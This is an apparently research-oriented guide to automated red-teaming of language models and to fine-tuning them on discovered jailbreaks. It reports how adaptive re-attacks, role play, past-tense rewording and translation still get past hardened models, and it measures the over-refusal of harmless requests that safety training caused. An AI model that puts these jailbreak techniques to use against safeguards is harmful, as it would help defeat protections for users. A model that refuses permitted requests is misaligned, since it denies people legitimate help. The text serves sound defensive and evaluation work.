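With *p*₀ = 0.2 and *β* = 9, the success rate is 8% after one draw, 73% after 100 and 79% after 1,000. Going from 100 draws to 1,000 adds only 6 points, so 100 is a reasonable place to stop. But 100 draws can't distinguish a request that never works from one that works once in 10,000. The share *p*₀ depends on the attack as much as on the target, as the two attacks on SAGE show.

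*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test to forecast how dangerous the worst query in a large deployment will be. The method measures each query's probability of producing a harmful response, even if the query never produces one in the test. The paper found that the logarithm of the highest probabilities tends to shrink toward zero by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in queries. For example, if the top query in 100 produces a harmful response with probability 10⁻³ and the top query in 1,000 does so with probability 10⁻², the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast is then 10^−1.33, or about 5%, for 10,000 queries and about 13% for 100,000.

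The team used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The queries asked Claude models from 2024 for dangerous chemical and biological information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that extrapolated from all queries. The forecasts depend on only the ten highest probabilities in the test, so an unlucky sample can make them inaccurate. Most of the experiments used the model's internal word probabilities, which a tester with ordinary access to a commercial model may not have.

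Jones and colleagues assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. An attacker who adapts, for example by running an archive search, could find working attacks much sooner than their forecast predicts.

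## Fine-tuning a model on the archive

When the search stops, the developer has a list of requests that the target should have refused. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, can teach the target to refuse them. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs an attack with a safe response, and training lowers this number:

loss = −log(probability of the safe response, given the attack), averaged over the examples

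The whole procedure has six steps:

1. Run the search several times against the same target, so that the data doesn't depend on one lucky or unlucky run.
2. Set some whole archives aside for testing.
3. Write a safe response to each remaining attack, and check that it really is safe.
4. Add requests that the model should answer, including harmless ones that look like attacks. Without them, the model may start refusing too much or lose other skills.
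5. Fine-tune the model.
6. Test safety, over-refusal and capability before and after, with the same tests and judges.

### The Rainbow Teaming experiment

Samvelyan and colleagues collected 15 archives, containing 1,500 attacks in total, against Llama 2-chat 7B, a model from 2023. They trained on 12 of the archives, which gave them 12 attacks per cell, and kept the other three for testing. Llama 2-chat 70B wrote the refusals, using a system prompt the team wrote for the purpose. Training used batches of 32, so one pass through the 1,200 examples took about 38 updates. The paper doesn't give the number of passes.

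| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate of 300 held-out attacks (GPT-4) | 92% | 0.3% |
| Success rate of 300 held-out attacks (Llama Guard) | 95% | 0.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 22.4% | 21.9% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions) | 41.2% | 40.5% |
| Safety score | 0.883 | 0.897 |
| Helpfulness score | 0.518 | 0.513 |

After fine-tuning, about one of the 300 attacks still worked according to GPT-4, and about two according to Llama Guard. The last two rows come from reward models, which rate the quality of responses. The paper gives no margin of error for the four lower rows, so the small losses in mathematics and knowledge could be due to chance.

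The team skipped step 4 and trained only on attacks. They blame this for the slight drop in helpfulness and expect that adding helpful data would reverse the drop, but they didn't test this.

They also didn't test for over-refusal. GSM8K and MMLU consist mostly of ordinary questions, so a model could keep its scores on both while refusing every harmless request that resembles an attack. This was a real risk, because a system prompt stressing safety had already made this model refuse some harmless questions. The results show that the model learned to refuse these attacks, but not how well it still tells them apart from harmless requests.

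### What a held-out archive tests

The team split the data by archive because attacks within an archive descend from one another, while attacks from separate runs share no ancestors. If the team had shuffled all 1,500 attacks before splitting them, many test attacks would have had a parent or sibling in the training data, and the model could have passed the test by memorizing training examples.

The test attacks still resemble the training attacks in other ways, because the same mutator wrote both from the same instructions for the same 100 cells. A model that had only learned to recognise the mutator's style could also do well. The 0.3% therefore measures how well the model refuses more attacks from the same search. A new search against the fine-tuned model still reached a success rate of 39%, although PAIR's attacks stopped working.

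Another experiment shows how narrow such protection can be. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) trained the base version of Llama 2 7B, which has no chat or safety training, on general instructions plus several public safety datasets, including one with "Do Anything Now" prompts, a well-known family of jailbreaks. Compared with training on general instructions alone, adding the safety datasets cut the success rate of that family from 66% to 27%. The success rate of a broader set of jailbreaks fell only from 71% to 68%, and that of plain harmful requests rose from 59% to 66%.

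*Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) uses a stricter split, testing only on topics and attack styles that were absent from training. Attack success rates on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models fell by 10% to 30%, much less than in Rainbow Teaming. The training method and the attacks also differed, so the stricter split may not be the only reason for the difference.

A tester could apply the same idea to an archive. Holding out two attack styles and two risk categories would leave 64 of the 100 cells for training, and 15 archives would still supply 60 test attacks whose style and category were both absent from training. The separation wouldn't be perfect, because an attack can inherit a frame from another style.

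A control would also help. The search selected the 300 attacks because they worked on one exact version of the model, so some might fail after any change to it. To measure this, the tester could fine-tune a second copy on the same number of ordinary examples and run the attacks on that copy too.

### Writing the safe responses

The model learns to imitate all the responses, so a harmful one would teach it to comply. This could easily happen, because Llama 2-chat 70B, which wrote the refusals for Rainbow Teaming, was itself vulnerable in at least 90% of cells when the search targeted it. The special system prompt presumably kept it from complying with the attacks, but the paper doesn't mention checking the responses.

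*WildTeaming at Scale* avoids the problem by never showing the jailbreak to the model that writes the refusals. GPT-3.5 wrote a refusal to the plain version of each harmful request, and the researchers then paired that refusal with the jailbreak version. Archive attacks often have no plain version, but another model could extract one. A judge should still read every response to the end. The same researchers removed all the refusals from an existing training set because some began by refusing and then gave the harmful answer.

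Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *TRIDENT*, instructed GPT-4o-mini to write refusals that identify what is harmful about the request, refer to the relevant ethical or legal principle, and offer constructive guidance. Stock phrases are easier to produce, but *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* warns that training on such a narrow range of refusals may limit how robust the model becomes.

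Unlike a list of attacks, an archive also contains the harmful response to each elite. Some training methods, of which direct preference optimisation (DPO) is the best known, use pairs of responses, one to prefer and one to avoid. For a successful attack, the stored response can serve as the one to avoid, so the developer only has to write the preferred one.

### Adding requests that the model should answer

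*WildTeaming at Scale* also measured what happens when the safety data contains only attacks. Its dataset, WildJailbreak, has four types of example: plain harmful requests, harmful jailbreaks, and harmless requests that resemble each of these. The researchers added different combinations to about 300,000 general instructions and trained the same Llama 2 7B base model on each mixture:

| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests that succeeded | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless jailbreak look-alikes refused | Harmless plain look-alikes refused |
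|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% | 8.4% |
| All four types | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Both harmful types | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% | 10.0% |
| Harmful jailbreaks only | 32.1% | 1.0% | 54.8% | 7.2% |
| Both plain types | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% | 6.4% |

The fourth row is the closest to training on an archive. That model refused almost every jailbreak, but also more than half of the harmless requests written in the same style. All these models were trained on the 300,000 general instructions, so ordinary helpful data alone doesn't prevent over-refusal. The training data also needs to include harmless requests that use role play, slang or a hypothetical frame.

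A developer can create harmless training examples by having the search's mutator rewrite harmless requests in each attack style. These examples make it harder for the model to decide what to refuse just by recognising the mutator's writing. The developer should keep some of them out of training to test for over-refusal afterwards.

The last column gives refusal rates on XSTest, a common over-refusal test made up of plain questions that only sound dangerous. The model trained on harmful jailbreaks alone refused 7.2% of them, fewer than the model with no safety data, so a developer who relied on XSTest would have missed the problem.

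That model also answered nearly a third of the plain harmful requests. Training on an archive without a column for plain requests, such as Rainbow Teaming's, could leave a model with the same weakness, so the training data should include plain requests too. The exact figures may not apply to Llama 2-chat, which already refused most plain requests and was fine-tuned on far fewer safety examples. The base model here had no earlier safety training.

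*ReSI* (2026), a recent paper on safety training, shows how broad the tests in step 6 can be:

| What it tests | Test set | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks like those in training | WildJailbreak | 2,000 |
| Existing safety defences | HarmBench | 400 |
| Challenging attacks | H-CoT | 50 |
| Adaptive attacks | X-Teaming | 159 |
| Answering harmless requests | XSTest | 250 |
| Reasoning | GPQA-Diamond | 198 |
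| Knowledge | MMLU-Pro | 1,000 |
| Following instructions | IFEval | 541 |

The smaller sets give only rough results. On the 50 prompts from H-CoT, one extra success raises the success rate by two percentage points. XSTest is the only over-refusal test on the list, so a developer training on an archive should add harmless requests written in the attack styles.

*ReSI* also sets aside 128 requests from the training pool to check the model during development (validation), and keeps the final test separate. A developer with 15 archives could train on 11, use one to choose settings such as the number of passes, and save three for the final test. Choosing settings based on the final test would make its result too optimistic.

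### Does variety help, or only quantity?

The case for training on an archive depends on the claim that varied attacks protect a model better than the same number of similar ones. Most experiments don't test this claim. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, adding 2,000 safety examples made a large difference, but the model needed up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general ones, to handle more than 95% of harmful and harmless requests correctly. A larger sample from a varied collection also contains more kinds of attack, so either quantity or variety could explain the gain from adding examples.

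The best evidence comes from Wu and colleagues, who compared training sets of equal size. They took one set of harmful requests and disguised it in three ways. The first version put every request in the past tense. The second used only ReNeLLM, a method that combines paraphrasing, restructuring and misspellings. The third mixed six methods, including these two, ciphers and role play. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on each and attacked it with seven test sets. GPT-4o-mini rated the responses for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success:

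| Training attacks | Average over seven test sets | Past-tense test | Role-play test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 41% | 44% |
| Past tense only | 24% | 12% | 49% |
| ReNeLLM only | 20% | 20% | 36% |
| Six methods mixed | 10% | 3% | 9% |

The averages are calculated from the published results. Training on past-tense attacks alone gave no protection against role play. The mixed set included role play, so its good result there is to be expected. More surprisingly, the mixed set also did better on past-tense attacks than the set made up only of those attacks.

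A difference in difficulty may explain part of this. Wu and colleagues included a disguised request in the mixed set only if it had succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B, the model they later trained. They describe no such filter for the other two sets, so those may have contained many attacks that the model already refused. In that case, the mixed set would have had an advantage even without its variety.

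Their test of wording avoids this problem because it uses no jailbreak methods. They trained separately on three sets of 3,000 requests: one with varied wording, one chosen for similarity, and one rewritten in simpler words. The average success rate over seven test sets was 12% after training on the varied requests and 19% after training on either of the others, compared with 27% without training. In another test, a model trained on only two of 14 risk categories did slightly better in those two than a model trained on all 14, but worse in the rest.

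*Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) varies the responses instead of the attacks. The researchers sampled harmful answers from a model and trained it to avoid them. Training on answers from a sampler designed for variety cut the attack success rate from 75% to 24%, compared with 36% for ordinary independent sampling and 41% for a third method. This result also favours variety, but it separates variety from quantity less clearly, because a sampler that finds more kinds of harmful answer may also find more of them.

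Dabas, Huynh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Adversarial Déjà Vu* that most new jailbreaks recombine a common set of skills. They report that training models on varied combinations of these skills protects them against jailbreaks that weren't in their training data. If so, the number of different skills in an archive matters more than the number of attacks, and a model might learn less from 10,000 attacks that all use the same few skills than from 1,000 varied ones.

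None of these experiments used attacks from a quality-diversity archive, and Samvelyan and colleagues trained on only one dataset. Training on their 1,200 attacks was enough to stop similar attacks, but the experiment doesn't show whether training on 1,200 less varied ones would have worked as well.

It would be fairly simple to test whether an archive's variety improves training. Without its filter against near-copies, Rainbow Teaming produces archives that are just as large and slightly more successful, but far more repetitive. A developer could train one copy of the model on 12 filtered archives and another on 12 unfiltered ones, with the same responses and settings, then attack both with a different method. Both sets should contain only successful attacks, to keep difficulty equal. If the two models did equally well, the extra variety would have made no measurable difference to training,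 though it would still be useful for diagnosis.

### How developers have used it

Meta's Llama 3 is the clearest documented case of this kind of training. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists Rainbow Teaming among several techniques Meta used to generate additional attacks for safety training. But most of the safety data came from people working for outside vendors, and the paper doesn't report how many examples came from Rainbow Teaming or how much they helped. Llama 3's safety is therefore not evidence that archive data works by itself.

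The paper gives more detail on how to use such data. Meta found that the quality of safety examples mattered more than their number. It also collected "borderline" prompts, which resemble attacks but deserve a helpful answer, and used a larger share of them in the more difficult risk areas. Throughout, the team tracked how often the model gave harmful answers and how often it refused harmless requests. Its internal tests contained more than 4,000 prompts for each language or capability.

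The right mixture depended on model size. The 8-billion-parameter version needed a larger share of safety data than the 70-billion version to become about as safe, and larger models were better at telling attacks from borderline prompts. A developer who works out the proportions on a small model should therefore recheck them on the large one.

After supervised fine-tuning, Meta also applied DPO to attacks and borderline prompts. Training worked especially well when the good and bad responses to a prompt were very different. A refusal and the harmful answer stored in an archive would usually differ this much.

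Two of Meta's other findings point to gaps in a typical archive. Safety training in English didn't carry over reliably to other languages, so a developer would need attacks in each language the product supports. Meta's testers also got more harmful answers from conversations than from single messages, but most published archives contain only single messages.

Researchers continue to train on automatically generated attacks. *ReSI* takes its safety data from WildJailbreak, whose jailbreaks came from language models combining tactics found in real users' chats. Its targets learn from attacks that already existed, whereas an archive would supply attacks selected against the model in training. Archive data is therefore more relevant to the model's current weaknesses, but the developer has to run new searches to get it. At the rate given earlier, 15 full Rainbow Teaming runs would take 210,000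 batched model calls, not counting the work of writing refusals.

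## Testing whether the gains hold against new attacks

After fine-tuning, a developer can test the model in three ways:

- A held-out test replays stored attacks from the original search that the developer kept out of training.
- A test with a different method uses attacks from another kind of search, or from people.
- A re-attack runs a new search against the fine-tuned model itself.

These tests usually get harder in this order. Samvelyan and colleagues ran all three on their fine-tuned Llama 2-chat 7B, a model from 2023:

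| Test | Success rate before | Success rate after | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 held-out attacks | 92% | 0.3% | GPT-4 |
| PAIR on JailbreakBench | 14% | 0% | Llama Guard |
| Re-attack, 100 cells | 92% | 39% | presumably GPT-4 |

After training, a new search with the same 2,000 iterations still breached about 39 of the 100 cells, although the held-out test alone suggests that training nearly solved the problem.

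### Why a re-attack finds what a held-out test misses

Stored attacks can't change, so they fail once the new model has learned to refuse them. A re-attack uses the new model's responses, so it can drop attacks that no longer work and build on those that do. If the model now refuses familiar role play but complies with an unusual version of it, the search can adapt that version for other cells.

The re-attack also gets far more attempts. The held-out test had three attacks per cell, while a full search writes about 320 candidates per cell. Suppose the fine-tuned model gave in to 0.3% of new candidates, the same share as in the held-out test, and that attempts were independent. The chance of at least one success in a cell would be

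1 − 0.997^320 = 62%

A failure rate of 0.3% would therefore be enough to breach most of the grid, even if the search learned nothing along the way.

The same formula gives a rough idea of how much the training helped. Breaching 92% of cells corresponds to about one success in 130 candidates, and breaching 39% to about one in 650, so each attempt became about five times less likely to succeed. The real chances surely differ between cells, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it describes the gain more usefully than either 0.3% or 39% alone.

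Which test matters more depends on the attacker. The held-out test better represents someone who copies a known jailbreak from a forum, while the re-attack better represents someone with a program and a large budget.

### How much the PAIR result shows

PAIR rarely succeeded even against the original model, which limits what the fall in its success rate from 14% to 0% can show. Samvelyan and colleagues take that fall as evidence that the training also protects against unfamiliar attacks. The 14% appears to be PAIR's 14 successes divided by JailbreakBench's 100 behaviours, but those successes covered only 11 behaviours and made up 0.7% of PAIR's attacks. JailbreakBench's stricter classifier found almost no successes even before the training.

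The fall in PAIR's successes from 11 behaviours to none is too large to be chance, so the training did stop some attacks, but it gives little evidence about stronger methods. Repeating the Rainbow Teaming search after fine-tuning would have been a much harder test, because that search had succeeded on nearly four times as many of the same behaviours. It is also unclear whether PAIR generated new prompts against the fine-tuned model or the team reused its old ones.

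### Repeating the attack and the training

Samvelyan and colleagues expect that several rounds of searching and fine-tuning would make the model more robust, but they stopped after one. The best-documented test of this idea is older and doesn't use an archive. Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, ran four rounds on a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model that had little safety training. Each round worked like this:

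1. An attacker model writes new prompts similar to those that worked in the previous round.
2. The target answers, and two reward models score each answer for safety and helpfulness.
3. The attacker trains on the prompts that succeeded.
4. The target trains on those of its own answers that scored well on both measures.

The table shows the share of unsafe answers according to the safety reward model:

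| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts written by people | 31.4% | 15.4% | 10.1% | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Prompts from a public Anthropic dataset | 26.7% | 15.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% | 6.9% |
| New attacks from the attacker model | – | 29.7% | 31.9% | 20.3% | 10.2% |

Repeated rounds helped, but 60% of the total improvement on the held-out prompts came from the first round. In round 2, new attacks worked slightly more often than in round 1, even though the target had become safer on both fixed sets. By round 4, new attacks still worked about twice as often as the held-out prompts. A developer who tracked only the fixed sets would have overestimated the progress.

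The reward model's scores overstated the gain, which isn't surprising because the model had also selected the training data. Unsafe answers to the held-out prompts fell by about half according to human labels, from 17.2% to 8.0%, but by 85% according to the reward model. Helpfulness was 3% to 4% lower after round 4 than after round 1.

Ge and colleagues stopped at round 4 because the attacker no longer produced enough successes to train on, and they suggest bringing in other attack methods or people then. An archive search would probably have the same problem. The re-attack on Llama 2-chat found about 39 working attacks per run, down from 92, so a second round would need more than twice as many runs to collect as many.

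The success rate can also fall because the attacker's attacks have become less varied. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw this happen when they trained attackers and targets together, and they warn that it may leave the target less robust to unfamiliar attacks. An archive should help keep the attacks varied, because the search has to attempt every combination of risk and style in every round. That is a good reason to try repeated rounds with an archive, but none of these studies did.

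Later work changes the format of the rounds. *MTSA* (2025) extends multi-round red-teaming to conversations of several messages. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) has the attacker and the target adapt to each other continuously. The developer can then reuse the trained attacker for testing, though it is probably more useful for testing other models than the target it trained against, which has already learned to resist it.

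### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

The difference between stored and live attacks also appears when the attack method stays the same. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train an attacker without giving it any jailbreak templates, then trained Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, to refuse the resulting attacks. Stored PAIR attacks never succeeded against the hardened model, according to JailbreakBench's judge.

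PAIR did much better when it ran live and could rewrite its attack after each refusal. The team measured this with the StrongREJECT score:

score = (1 − refusal) × (convincingness + specificity − 2) ÷ 8

The refusal rating is 1 if the model refuses and 0 if it doesn't, and the other two ratings run from 1 to 5. The overall score is 0 for a refusal and 1 for a fully convincing and specific harmful answer. When PAIR attacked the trained model live, its average score was only 20% to 28% lower than against the original model. The stored and live tests used different measures, so we can't calculate the exact gap between their results, but the developer would draw opposite conclusions from them.

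The hardened model had other weaknesses. A set of handwritten jailbreaks, mostly based on fixed role-play personas, succeeded 27.8% of the time. Translating JailbreakBench requests into less common languages worked slightly better than before the training, with the average score rising from 0.04 to 0.115. The average score across five attack methods not used in training still fell by 43%. These results come from one cycle of attack and training, so they don't show whether further cycles would close the gaps.

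*The Attacker Moves Second* found that defences with success rates near zero on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks. Many defences train on specific attacks and rely on the model to generalise, but real attackers can always try others. Human red-teamers succeeded against every defence in the study, even with limited feedback. Automated attacks were less reliable, so a failed automated re-attack doesn't prove that a model is robust.

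Some defenders have accepted this criticism and now test their own work the same way. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares fixed and adaptive attacks on several existing defences for agents. With Qwen3-4B as the underlying model, the strongest fixed attack on each defence succeeded 21.7% of the time on average, and the strongest adaptive attack 41.8%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the adaptive average was 11.5 percentage points higher than the fixed one. Adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time against some defences that fixed attacks rarely beat.

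The same paper gives two reasons for these failures. Many defences examine each piece of text separately instead of checking whether the agent's actions still serve the user's task. Defences trained on attacks are also brittle when the training examples cover too few strategies. The second reason supports training on a varied archive, although prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaks and the study didn't use archive data.

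Training on a wider range of attacks is a sensible response, but attacks used for training can no longer test whether the gains hold against new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* cautions against treating its attacks as a target for defences to optimise against. Likewise, once a developer has trained on the results of a re-attack, the next evaluation needs a new search, preferably with a different method.

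Fixed tests are still useful because failing one is informative. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tests defences that screen or alter a model's input, using only prompts already in public circulation. It doesn't take an unusually determined attacker to break a defence that fails against these prompts. A developer can therefore run the held-out test first, since it takes less work, and re-attack only if the model passes.

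### Over-refusal

A model that refuses everything passes every safety test, so any gain in safety should be reported with a measure of over-refusal. The usual method is to send harmless requests that look harmful and count how many the model refuses. *Just Enough Shifts* (2025) instead reports the share of such requests that the model answers, alongside the share of harmful requests that it refuses. It uses four main test sets of 150 to 1,977 prompts each, plus a fifth from an unfamiliar source.

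Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, measured the cost of training on successful attacks. They sampled 64 responses to each of 5,000 jailbreaks and had three classifiers vote on whether each response was harmful. The attacks that succeeded most often became the training data, paired with safe responses that the model itself had given on other tries. For Llama-3-8B, a model from 2024, the results were:

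| Training data | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless look-alikes refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| Ordinary harmless requests | 12.8% | 32.4% | 4.7% |
| Hardest attacks | 2.1% | 83.8% | 32.0% |
| Hardest attacks and harmless look-alikes | 5.1% | 49.0% | 14.3% |
| Random attacks and harmless look-alikes | 7.9% | 30.0% | 16.7% |

Training on the hardest attacks alone stopped most jailbreaks, but the model then refused more than four in five harmless requests written in a similar style and about a third of plain harmless requests. Adding an equal number of harmless look-alikes to the training data reversed much of this over-refusal, though the model still refused twice as many look-alikes as before training. In *WildTeaming at Scale*, similar data had prevented nearly all over-refusal, perhaps because the training started from a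 base model and included hundreds of thousands of other instructions.

The last two rows are the most relevant to archives. Choosing the hardest attacks instead of random ones reduced successful jailbreaks by about 3 points, but increased refusals of harmless look-alikes by 19 points. An archive keeps the strongest attack it finds for each cell, so its data probably resembles the hardest attacks. A developer who trains on it may need more than one harmless example per attack, or may do better by adding some of the weaker attacks the search discarded.

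Gupta and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, on harmless requests alone. The success rate of the main set of jailbreaks fell from 20.1% to 11.8%, but the rate on another safety test rose slightly. The control copy recommended in the previous section would reveal such a side effect.

Easy tests can miss over-refusal. The model hardened by Markasserithodi and colleagues refused none of 100 ordinary requests, which the paper's abstract reports as a 0% false-refusal rate. But it refused more of XSTest's harmless questions than it had before hardening, especially those involving fiction or role play. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, also fell from 7.42 to 5.50.

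### How far post-training carries over

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which came from Anthropic's Fellows Program. They asked AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to invent training methods against ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks. Each method could train a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The agents tried to raise the model's scores on several benchmarks without access to the test questions, and an automatic check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

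The study measures progress as the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

headroom closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

If a model resists 60% of attacks before training and 90% after, the method has closed 75% of the gap to full resistance. In the jailbreak tests, the target model was Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters), and the attacks used adversarial suffixes, role-play personas and rewritten requests. The best of 152 methods closed 67% of the gap, averaged over the benchmarks.

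The top method also improved the model's score on StrongREJECT, a benchmark that the agents never saw and that uses a different family of jailbreaks. A leading method made the larger Olmo 7B safer on this benchmark too. Olmo 7B has only 1.8 times as many parameters as the original model; the paper's headline figure of "up to 4.7× larger" is for a different failure, power-seeking. The team also used StrongREJECT to choose which leading method to try on Olmo 7B, so the result for that model isn't fully independent.

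Chen and colleagues then examined what made the methods generalise, and found that training against one fixed set of attacks improved scores on that set but barely changed them on other tests. Three teams of agents each optimised for a single jailbreak benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed 69% of the headroom on HarmBench, 24% on JailbreakBench and 79% on StrongREJECT. On the tests that each team hadn't optimised for, the winning methods changed the score by less than 0.03 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

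Some of the apparent gains came from models refusing harmless requests. On HarmBench, methods that failed the over-refusal check achieved 80% of the possible improvement, while those that passed achieved 29%. The most extreme model answered only 6% of harmless requests, though the check required at least 58%. Without this check, a leaderboard would have ranked models that refused too much above those that didn't.

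The best jailbreak method also lowered the score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, by roughly 10 points. It still passed the check on general abilities because, with 200 test prompts, the check could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Across the ten failures, scores on MMLU and GSM8K mostly held steady. Samvelyan and colleagues measured capability with only those two tests, so they could have missed a similar loss.

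These results make it more plausible that safety training can generalise when it targets several kinds of attack at once. However, the jailbreak tests were fixed benchmarks and audits of one to five turns in which another model invented new attacks. Neither tests a model as hard as a search with thousands of attempts, so we can't predict from this study how these models would do in a re-attack.

### Reporting a gain

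A report on a fine-tuned model should give the number of breached cells, because coverage includes failed attacks and may not change at all. The following steps make the comparison fair:

1. Fix the grid, judge, system prompt and number of queries to the target. Use the same number for both models, even if a stopping rule would end one search earlier.
2. Search the original model and the fine-tuned model from the same starting prompts, several times each. Run the fine-tuned model's search once more starting from the old archive, since a real attacker may have it.
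3. Have a judge that didn't guide the search count the breached cells, and check a sample by hand. List the cells that training closed, those that stayed open and any that opened.
4. Repeat both searches on a second grid, with risk categories and attack styles that the training data didn't use.
5. Run a different attack method live against both models.
6. Report over-refusal on harmless requests written in the attack styles, along with general abilities and instruction following. Include a control model fine-tuned only on ordinary requests.

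Suppose training reduces the number of breached cells on the first grid from 92 to 39, as in Rainbow Teaming, and on a second grid of 100 cells from 90 to 75. It closed 53 cells on the grid that supplied the training data but only 15 on the other, so most of the protection is specific to the attacks it covered. If the second grid's count had also fallen to about 40, the developer would have good evidence that the model had learned to resist attacks more generally.
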